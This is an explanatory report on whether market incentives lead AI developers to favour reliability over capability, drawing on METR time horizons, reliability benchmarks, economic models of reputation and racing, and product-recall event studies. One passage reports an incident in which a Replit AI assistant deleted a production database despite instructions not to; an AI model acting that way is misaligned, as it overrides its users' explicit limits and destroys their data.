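# Whether market incentives lead firms to trade capability for reliability

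## Reliability, capability and the ways a market can reward them

A firm developing a product can use its engineers' time to make the product do more or to make it fail less, and buyers pay for both. Carmakers and software companies have always had to weigh the two, considering the effects on sales, warranty claims, lawsuits and the share price. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice with systems that can do impressive work on one attempt and fail at the same work on the next. If these failures cost developers enough money, profit alone should lead them to hold back an unreliable system or sell a less capable one that works reliably. Otherwise, it falls to regulators or the firms' own restraint to keep unreliable systems off the market.

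Capability is the hardest or most valuable work a system can do when it succeeds. Reliability is how consistently the system does work within its ability without making harmful errors. A program that solves a hard problem one time in ten is very capable but unreliable, while a pocket calculator is very reliable but can do only simple work. Predictability is the part of reliability that concerns how well a user can tell in advance what the system will do and where it will fail. It is worth distinguishing because people can plan around failures they expect, as when someone who knows that a program garbles dates checks them.

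### Success half the time and success four times in five

The best-known measurements that separate capability from reliability come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tests agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives each agent a "time horizon", which is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. METR runs the agent six times on each of a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons describe how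 difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a task takes a human, the predicted chance of success is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon therefore depends only on β, and it is larger when the curve is flatter.

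Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to its tracker in December 2025, had a very flat success curve. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 50% horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had recorded, while its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

For Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, METR gives the 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours" because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is less certain. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives 3 hours 6 minutes, while the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads four hours off METR's chart. On either figure, the 50% horizon is at least four times as long as the 80% horizon.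 The 80% horizon still rose from under half an hour to more than three hours in about five months, though the two models faced different task sets because METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistical model. METR (2026) reported in March that most reasonable alternatives to its curve lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily more difficult. An 80% horizon within that flat range is hard to estimate precisely, since a small change in success rates moves it by many minutes. But Opus 4.5's gap runs from 27 minutes to almost five hours, nearly all of it in the range where difficulty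 rises steadily, so the tasks it completed half the time were harder than those it completed 80% of the time.

Many uses of software need a success rate far above 80%. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% with the formula above gives roughly seven seconds. That estimate isn't credible, because it extends the curve too far, but it does illustrate that a five-hour headline figure is little guarantee of success on work that has to be correct.

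Benchmarks also make agents look more reliable than they are. Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, a limitation METR itself had listed, so an agent can make an error and try again without penalty. Agents do less well on work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upward for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He estimates around nine minutes for Google. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's three or four hours arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an insider would finish sooner.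 Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, and thinks the gap is larger still.

An agent's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A buyer who knows only an agent's time horizon can't predict differences like these.

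### How errors compound

Small error rates add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps fail independently, and any one error ruins the task. Its chance of completing an n-step task is then p^n. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Somebody watching only a handful of steps would struggle to tell the two agents apart.

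The same formula gives the agent's horizons in steps. With 99% success per step, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step one. With 99.9%, those horizons grow to about 693 and 223 steps. Cutting errors per step tenfold makes both horizons about ten times longer, so an improvement that an engineer would call better reliability on each step looks from outside like the ability to do harder work.

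In this simple model, the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The measured ratio for Opus 4.5 is nearly 11, so the simple model must be missing something. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest what it is. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, some of which were beyond its ability, rather than spread evenly as random slips would be.

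That makes an 80% horizon a mixed measure, because it combines tasks the agent cannot do with tasks it can do but only sometimes completes. Only the inconsistent ones are failures of reliability in the strict sense. It also makes predictability valuable. A buyer who could sort these tasks beforehand would give GPT-5 only the third it always completes and get nearly perfect results, while a buyer who can't sort them would get an agent that succeeds about half the time.

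### Measuring reliability apart from capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability with raw success taken out of it. The group, at Princeton University, borrowed its scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and ended up with twelve metrics under four headings:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, the same actions in the same order, and similar costs. For outcomes, the score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.
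- **Robustness** compares accuracy under disturbance with accuracy in normal conditions. The disturbances are failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Calibration asks whether the jobs it rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time, and discrimination asks whether it gives its successes higher confidence than its failures. A third metric, the Brier score, combines the two.
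- **Safety** is 1 minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule times the average severity when it does.

An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because the measure is designed to exclude capability. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

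The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction, and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

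Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke far fewer rules, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers had deliberately trained for both. Outcome consistency stayed low. Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving the same problem. If that reading of the training is right, reliability improves where developers work on it, rather than automatically as models get larger.

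The three companies' models also scored similarly for reliability, so on these tests a buyer could not have got a much more reliable agent by switching supplier. Two benchmarks are limited evidence about the whole industry, though. The group also connected each model to its tools in only one way per benchmark, and used another language model to judge safety. The result does not contradict METR's rising 80% horizons, which go up whenever an agent learns to do something new. The Princeton tests measured reliability apart from accuracy, and that hardly changed.

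### What a firm gives up, and when it gives up nothing

Testing for longer is the most obvious way to trade capability for reliability, but testing for rare failures takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 100 runs, a tester needs about 300 consecutive runs without a failure, and for less than once in 1,000, about 3,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, much as aircraft systems need certification before they fly. A firm that does this releases later and forgoes revenue, and perhaps a lead over its rivals, in the meantime.

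A firm can also restrict the agent's permissions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent without permission to delete can't do this even if it misreads its instructions, but a person then has to make any legitimate deletions.

Alternatively, the firm can replace free reasoning with a fixed procedure. Programmers write the order of steps into ordinary code, and the model fills in only the parts that need language or judgement. In the Princeton tests, agents chose much the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and a fixed order removes that variation. In exchange, the firm gives up the ability to handle cases the programmers did not foresee. Whether it accepts such a trade depends on how its profits respond to reliability and to capability.

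Some improvements make agents more reliable without sacrificing capability. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Firms will make improvements like these without any penalty for failure, because the demand for capability already rewards them. A penalty has to encourage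 the remaining improvements, which make a product safer but also delay or limit it.

### How failure can cost a firm

Capability is easy to sell because buyers can watch a demonstration or compare benchmark scores before paying. Most agent benchmarks report a single accuracy figure from a single run. Buyers mostly discover how reliable a product is by using it after the sale, so much of a firm's reward for reliability comes from avoiding losses.

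Customers can impose that loss by leaving, by paying less, or by keeping the product away from important work. How severely they react should depend on whether a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent working alone, if nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong. They also note that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the code. Courts can award damages, and regulators can fine a firm or restrict its product. Insurers can raise premiums, exclude certain failures or refuse cover before anything has gone wrong. Investors sell shares when they expect any of these costs, so a fall in the share price can combine expected losses from customers, courts and insurers.

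All of these channels depend on the same three conditions. First, someone has to notice the failure. On τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and a real customer whose refund is a few dollars short may never check. Second, someone has to trace the failure to the firm that caused it, a step known as attribution. This is harder when both a model provider, which trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it, and a deployer, which builds that model into its own product, contributed to the failure. Third, the firm has to bear the loss. It may not if a contract caps its liability, or if the harm falls on a bystander who is not a customer and does not sue.

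A firm pays for a failure only if people notice it, trace it to the firm, and recover the loss, so the shortfalls at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people notice half of a firm's failures, trace half of those to the firm, and recover half of the loss from the ones they trace. The firm then pays for an eighth of the harm it causes.

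## When a profit-seeking firm gives up capability for reliability

The amount of harm that must reach a firm before it builds a more reliable product depends on how much capability it would have to give up. Suppose two AI systems cost the same to build and run. System A does tasks worth 10 to the buyer and succeeds 90% of the time. System B can do only simpler tasks, worth 7, but succeeds 98% of the time. Each failure costs the buyer L, in addition to the lost value of the task.

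An average task is then worth 9 − 0.1L with A and 6.86 − 0.02L with B. A is worth 2.14 more when L is zero, but its lead shrinks by 0.08 for each unit of L, so B is worth more once L exceeds 26.75. A is therefore the better buy for someone drafting emails, who loses perhaps 2 when a draft is useless. Someone making payments loses 100 when one goes astray, so A would lose them money on average and they should buy B.

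A firm that can charge what its system is worth will make the same choice out of self-interest if buyers bear the whole loss. If buyers bear only half and other people bear the rest, the threshold doubles to 53.5. At L = 50, buyers will then pay 6.5 for A and 6.36 for B, so the firm sells A. Net of everyone's losses, however, A is worth 4 per task and B is worth 5.86. If courts made the seller pay the other half of the loss, A's seller would owe 2.5 per task and B's only 0.5, and B would again be more profitable. In general, when a share φ of the loss reaches the firm, through lower prices or through damages, the threshold is 26.75/φ. For the firm in the earlier example that pays for an eighth of the harm it causes, the threshold is 214.

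Technical progress changes the threshold too. If A's success rate rises to 95%, B is the better choice only when L exceeds 88. If A stays at 90% but its tasks become worth 20, the threshold is about 139. So giving up capability gets harder to justify while capability is growing quickly, unless the losses also grow. They may grow if people hand over more important work.

### One product for different buyers

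Some buyers lose more than others when a product fails. A firm that sells one product at one price has to please the marginal buyer, who is closest to not buying and may care less about reliability than the average customer does. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributed the problem to the fact that prices don't show how much customers who are more eager to buy value quality.

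Suppose a firm has two customers. A casual user loses 10 from a failure. A business loses 60, but gets an extra 6 from either system because it would otherwise have to use expensive staff. System A is worth 8 to the casual user and 9 to the business, while System B is worth 6.66 and 11.66. To keep both customers, the firm can charge no more than the casual user will pay, so it earns 16 from A or 13.32 from B. Selling B to the business alone would earn 11.66. The firm therefore sells A to both, even though selling B to both would create more value (18.32 against 17).

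Without the extra 6, the result reverses because the business becomes the reluctant customer, and the firm earns most by selling B to both. In this example, the extra 6 gives the firm a reason to forgo reliability because it makes the customer with the most to lose willing to buy anyway.

The firm could also sell both systems, A at 8 and B at 10.66, which is worth doing if the second system costs less than 2.66 to develop. Software companies often sell several versions, and *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a monopolist that does so. Its costs depend only on its best version, because it can make lesser ones for free by removing features. Ideally everyone would get the best version, and the firm would keep improving it until the next improvement cost as much as it was worth to buyers on average. But the monopolist earns from an improvement only by raising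 the price of the top version, and only by as much as the least keen of that version's buyers will pay, so it stops too early. With the functions used in the paper's illustrations, the ideal quality works out at 1 and the quality of the monopolist's best version at about 0.65, and roughly a fifth of buyers get a degraded version.

Quality in that model is anything all buyers want more of, so it could equally be capability. The model fits reliability because the firm pays most of the cost of finding and removing a fault only once, and the fix improves every copy sold.

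### Quality that buyers cannot see

So far we have assumed that buyers know how often each system fails. In practice, a buyer who tries A on ten tasks has a 35% chance of seeing no failures, so a short trial can make A look as reliable as B.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers can't judge quality before they pay. They offer a price that reflects average quality, sellers of better goods can't recover their costs at that price, and the better goods leave the market. Suppose L is 50 and buyers bear all of it, so that A is worth 4 and B is worth 5.86, but B now costs 3 per task to supply and A costs 2, because B needs more testing. After these costs, B still yields 0.86 more per task than A. But if buyers can't tell the two apart, they pay the same for both, and any seller of B can save 1 per task by quietly supplying A. All the sellers do this, buyers come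 to expect it, and the extra 0.86 is lost.

Repeat business can solve this. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that sellers will keep quality up if the price is far enough above cost that they have something to lose. Let p be the price, c_H and c_L the costs of supplying high and low quality, and r the discount rate, by which the firm marks down money it receives one period later.

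A firm that keeps quality up earns p − c_H now and in every later period, which is worth (p − c_H)(1 + r)/r today. A firm that cuts quality earns p − c_L once and then loses its customers. Keeping quality up therefore pays if

(p − c_H)(1 + r)/r ≥ p − c_L.

Multiplying both sides by r and cancelling rp gives

p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L).

A firm that cheats saves c_H − c_L once but loses its profits in every later period. If competition drives the price down to c_H, those profits are zero, so the firm always cheats. This holds even if customers tell each other about bad products instantly and at no cost, as Klein and Leffler assumed.

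In the example c_H − c_L is 1, so at a discount rate r of 5% a year B's seller needs a premium of only 0.05 over cost. This is far less than the 0.86 buyers will pay before they do better buying A openly at its cost of 2. But Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working-paper version of his article, also showed that the seller needs a higher premium when detection is slow or patchy. If buyers take n years to discover the true quality, r becomes (1 + r)^n − 1. If they discover it in only a fraction d of years, r becomes r/d. Similarly, for a firm with a yearly chance h of losing its customers anyway, for instance to a rival's better model, r becomes (1 + r)/(1 − h) − 1.

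| Circumstances, at a discount rate of 5% a year | Premium needed |
|---|---|
| Buyers discover quality after one year | 0.05 |
| Buyers discover quality after four years | 0.22 |
| Buyers discover quality in one year out of ten | 0.50 |
| The firm has a 30% yearly chance of losing its customers anyway | 0.50 |
| Both of the last two | 5.00 |

Reputation can keep a firm reliable despite either rapid turnover or failures that are hard to notice, but with both together, the firm would need a premium far higher than buyers would pay. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting higher sales needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose. But if everyone knows when a firm will stop selling, no premium works. The firm will cheat in its last period, so buyers won't pay extra then. That leaves the firm no future premium to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then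 too, and so on back to the start.

A premium also attracts new firms, which would normally push the price back down. Klein and Leffler argue that buyers who understand the sellers' costs will refuse a lower price, because they can see that it gives the seller a reason to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising and expensive shopfronts, and this spending acts as collateral. But Klein and Leffler accept that most buyers don't know the costs well enough to tell whether a low price is a bargain or a reason for the seller to cheat. They also assume that buyers know who made the product. If buyers don't, one firm's bad product reduces sales across the whole industry, and each firm has little reason to be careful.

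A minimum standard lowers the premium needed to sustain a reputation. If a regulator bans the worst products and raises c_L from 2 to 2.5, every premium in the table halves. Shapiro weighs this benefit against the loss to buyers who would have preferred the cheap product. Even without cheating, reputation is an imperfect substitute for information. In Shapiro (1982), *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, a firm that chooses its quality once and for all chooses lower quality than it would if buyers were fully informed, because the reward for quality arrives late.

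### Racing to be first

Competition can also reduce reliability by pushing firms to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The failure it considers is a disaster rather than an ordinary product error, but the same reasoning applies to any product whose maker can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

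Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The parameter e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

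Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, the difference between s for winning and s(1 − e) for losing to an equally careful rival. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and a disaster is now more likely by ε in those cases. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost balance, at se/μ = 1/n. That gives

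s = μ/(en),

and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and equals Δ/e up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. These are the disaster probabilities that the formulas give:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
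|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Having more rivals usually raises the risk, and so does knowing more about capability. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then decides the race and competitors gain little by cutting precautions.

Teams in this model share fully in any disaster they cause and still skimp. Making firms bear the consequences of failure therefore does not by itself end a race, though a heavier penalty slows it. Doubling the gap between success and disaster has the same effect as halving e. It doubles s, up to its maximum of 1, when teams know either every team's capability or none, not even their own. The increase is smaller when each team knows only its own capability.

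The most important assumption is that the race ends with one winner, after which customers cannot switch and the other firms cannot improve their products. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, drop this assumption and consider firms that race continually to stay ahead. They expected a firm to cut testing when it values speed more, and its rivals to do the same in response. The firms could all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products. In the worst case, they continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

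Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm from unsafe products. They give several reasons why AI companies pay for less of it:

- Customers can't inspect a complex model, any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. They could wait and see which systems fail, but some people would get hurt in the meantime.
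- The companies may not know how safe their own systems are, and an overconfident firm underinvests even when its customers care.
- Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a court's risk-scoring software misjudges.
- A very large loss could exceed what the firm or its insurer is able to pay.

Their claim about customers now holds only in part. Buyers in 2026 can consult tests of consistency and calibration like those of Rabanser and colleagues. These tests did not exist in 2019, but they still cover only a small range of work.

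Askell and colleagues also qualify their main assumption, acknowledging that being first may bring little advantage because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. Outside AI, researchers have measured more directly whether competition lowers quality.

### Competition, speed and quality in structural biology

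Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public repository, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025) used this repository in *Race to the Bottom* because it records when teams worked on the same protein and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. The scores let them measure how carefully a team worked separately from how important the protein is.

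In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but increases the risk that someone else publishes first. The most important projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them most and do them least well.

To test this, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were about 60% more likely to be part of a race, though the chance was still only around 10%. Teams finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

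The difficulty of the proteins doesn't seem to explain why work on promising ones was poorer. Controlling for the size and complexity of the molecule barely changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose scientists have public funding to map a wide range of proteins and less need to publish first. Their work on promising proteins suffered less, though it should have been just as poor if difficulty were the cause. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks when Hill and Stein described a project as more competitive.

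The evidence is stronger on quality than on speed. Among structures from the same lead scientist, the quality gap is still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the time gap falls to about a month and a half and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Scientists may be cutting corners in ways that don't show up in the dates.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams in this field that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and that the winner did not take all the credit. So racing can lower quality even without the all-or-nothing prize that Armstrong and colleagues assumed. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

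However, the study measures the effects of racing when the reward for quality is weak. Scientists don't sell protein structures, so no customer pays less for a poor one and no court awards damages. A firm whose customers leave after a failure has a stronger incentive to maintain quality.

### When rivalry makes products more reliable

Competition can reward quality even when customers aren't experts. In Rogerson (1983), *Reputation and Product Quality*, buyers can judge a product only imperfectly even after using it, yet better firms have more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. Metrick and Zeckhauser make a similar argument for markets where only some buyers can recognise quality. Good producers may charge the same price as bad ones but sell more, a pattern they found among both mutual funds and carmakers. A reliable firm may therefore profit from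 its reliability even if it can't charge extra for it.

Rivals can also serve customers whom an established firm neglects. In the example with the casual user and the business, the firm selling A to both would gain at most 2.66 by developing B for the business, because it would lose the sale of A to that customer. A newcomer with no such sale to lose could charge the business up to 10.66 for B, or up to 2.66 if the first firm gave A away.

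Competition may lower the quality of the best product available. When Dall'Ara and Sartori add competitors to their model, the highest quality on the market falls below even the monopolist's, but more buyers get the undegraded version. A firm well ahead of its rivals can also give up some of its lead to do more testing, while one with a competitor close behind may feel it can't.

### Which choice theory predicts

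A profit-seeking firm should choose the more capable system when:

- failures are cheap, or a person catches them before they do damage;
- bystanders bear most of the loss and can't recover it from the firm;
- the firm sells a single version, and the customers with the most to lose would buy it anyway;
- failures take so long to notice, or products are replaced so quickly, that the premium needed to protect a reputation is more than buyers will pay;
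- being first is worth a lot, rivals are close, and skipping tests saves real time.

It should give up capability for reliability when:

- enough of the loss comes back to it, through prices, damages or insurance, to outweigh what buyers would pay for the extra capability;
- at least some customers can tell reliable products from unreliable ones, know who made them, and can switch;
- it earns a margin on each sale and expects to keep its customers for years;
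- the customers it is struggling to win are the ones a failure would hurt most.

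## What product recalls cost shareholders

Since the 1980s, economists have used product recalls to measure how much of a failure's cost the firm bears. Each recall has an announcement date, so they can compare a listed firm's share price just before and just after it. The change in price is a rough measure of what investors expect the defect to cost the firm.

Investors' guesses about the cost of a recall are useful because the actual costs are hard to add up. *Effects of Meat Recalls on Firms' Stock Prices* (Pozo and Schroeder, 2013) notes that even a company at the centre of a food scare often lacks the data to work out its total losses. After Hudson Foods recalled 25 million pounds of ground beef in 1997, it lost its largest customer, Burger King, and Tyson Foods bought the company. Most of the damage went beyond the cost of the beef.

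### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a share would have earned without the news, and treats the rest of its movement as the effect of the news. The usual benchmark is the market model:

R_it = α_i + β_i R_mt + ε_it

Here R_it is the return on share i on day t, and R_mt is the return on a market index. β_i measures how strongly the share moves with the market, α_i is the share's average return when the market return is zero, and ε_it is the remaining part of the return. Pozo and Schroeder fit the model to 250 trading days that end 11 days before the recall, so that the recall can't distort the benchmark. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one the model predicts, and the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, the days around the announcement.

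Suppose a company's shares have an α of 0 and a β of 1.2, and the company announces a recall on day 0, when the market happens to be falling.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| 0 | −2.0% | −2.4% | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| +1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Sum | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.7% | −1.5% |

The share price fell by 2.7%, but the market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that, which leaves a cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −1.5%. If the firm was worth $50 billion, the recall cost its shareholders $750 million. If repairs and damages come to $250 million, the other $500 million is the reputational penalty.

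Researchers usually interpret that penalty as lost future business, but it also includes the cost of any tighter regulation that investors expect. Because the penalty is calculated by subtraction, any error in the $250 million estimate changes it by the same amount.

A single recall proves very little. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day when there is no news, its three-day sum varies by about 2.6% (1.5% times the square root of 3), so a CAR of −1.5% is well within its ordinary movement. Researchers therefore average over many recalls and test whether the average differs from zero. If N recalls have an average CAR of m and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

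t = m / (s/√N),

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (2018), in *Product recalls*, found an average CAR of −1.87% and a standard deviation of 7.64% across 296 recalls, which gives a t of about −4.2.

A longer window catches news that leaked early or that investors were slow to absorb, but it adds noise. With the share above, detecting an average CAR of −1.5% would take about 12 similar recalls using a three-day window and 44 using an eleven-day window. The test also assumes that the recalls are independent. Defective airbags from one supplier, Takata, led to recalls at more than 20 carmakers. When shares fall together for a common reason, the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers have shown the same problem with data breaches.

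Investors may also expect a recall before it is announced. If they think it 60% likely, the share price already reflects 60% of the loss, and the announcement lowers it by only the remaining 40%. A measured loss of $750 million would then mean a true loss of nearly $1.9 billion.

### When a loss is large enough to deter

A firm has to decide how much to test before it knows whether anything is wrong, so it has to weigh a possible $750 million loss by the chance that it happens. Suppose $300 million of extra testing would catch a certain kind of defect. If the firm knew the defect was there and would come to light, the tests would be worth the money. If the defect has only a 30% chance of coming to light, the expected loss is $225 million and the firm does better to skip the tests. If also only one new model in four has such a defect, the expected loss falls to about $56 million.

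The tests pay for themselves only if d × q × L exceeds C, where d is the chance that the defect exists, q is the chance that it comes to light, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of the tests. In this example, L would have to exceed $4 billion, or 8% of the firm's value.

Event studies estimate only L. Their samples contain only recalls, so they provide no information about defects that nobody found. The studies also rarely include what prevention would have cost.

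### Cars

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied drug and car recalls. They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall campaigns, according to Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) in *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*. Bernon and colleagues report that Jarrell and Peltzman's average abnormal return was −0.81% on the day before the announcement.

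Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly disputed this in 1988. They corrected what they considered errors of method, reclassified the data for 1975 to 1981 and found "little evidence" of a significant effect, according to *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China* (Zhao, Li and Flynn, 2013). If the effect disappeared when the same data were reclassified, it can't have been very large or very regular. But Barber and Darrough (1996) again found that share prices fell significantly after recalls by American and Japanese carmakers.

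Like Barber and Darrough's study, most later samples show that shares fall, though not by much. *Product Recall*, a 2024 review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, summarises four of these samples, by Germann and colleagues (2014), Gao and colleagues (2015), Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), and Astvansh and Eshghi (2023). The table also includes the car recalls from Bernon and colleagues.

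| Study | Car recalls | Window in days | Average CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germann and colleagues | 55, 2005–2012 | −1 to 0 | −0.37% |
| Gao and colleagues | 105, 2005–2012 | 0 to 1 | −0.89% |
| Liu, Shankar and Yun | 280, 2005–2015 | −2 to 2 | −0.69% |
| Bernon and colleagues | 150, 2005–2014 | −1 to 1 | −0.78% |
| Astvansh and Eshghi | 612, 2009–2019 | −2 to 0 | −0.22% |

For a carmaker worth $50 billion, these averages amount to between $110 million and $445 million per recall. The samples cover many of the same years and probably many of the same recalls, so the five results aren't independent. The smallest sample's result is only marginally significant.

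Bromiley and Marcus (1989) compared the fall in carmakers' share prices after recalls with what the companies stood to gain by selling defective cars, and concluded that the fall was too small to deter them. Their data are old, but the average falls found since then have not been large enough to suggest that their conclusion is out of date.

Some recalls cost shareholders more than others. Gao and colleagues found larger losses when the US road-safety regulator initiated the recall and when the press covered it more. Astvansh and Eshghi found larger losses after longer investigations, but no difference in investors' reactions when a supplier had made the defective part. Carmakers therefore have a reason to check the parts they buy, since they can't expect investors to excuse a supplier's fault.

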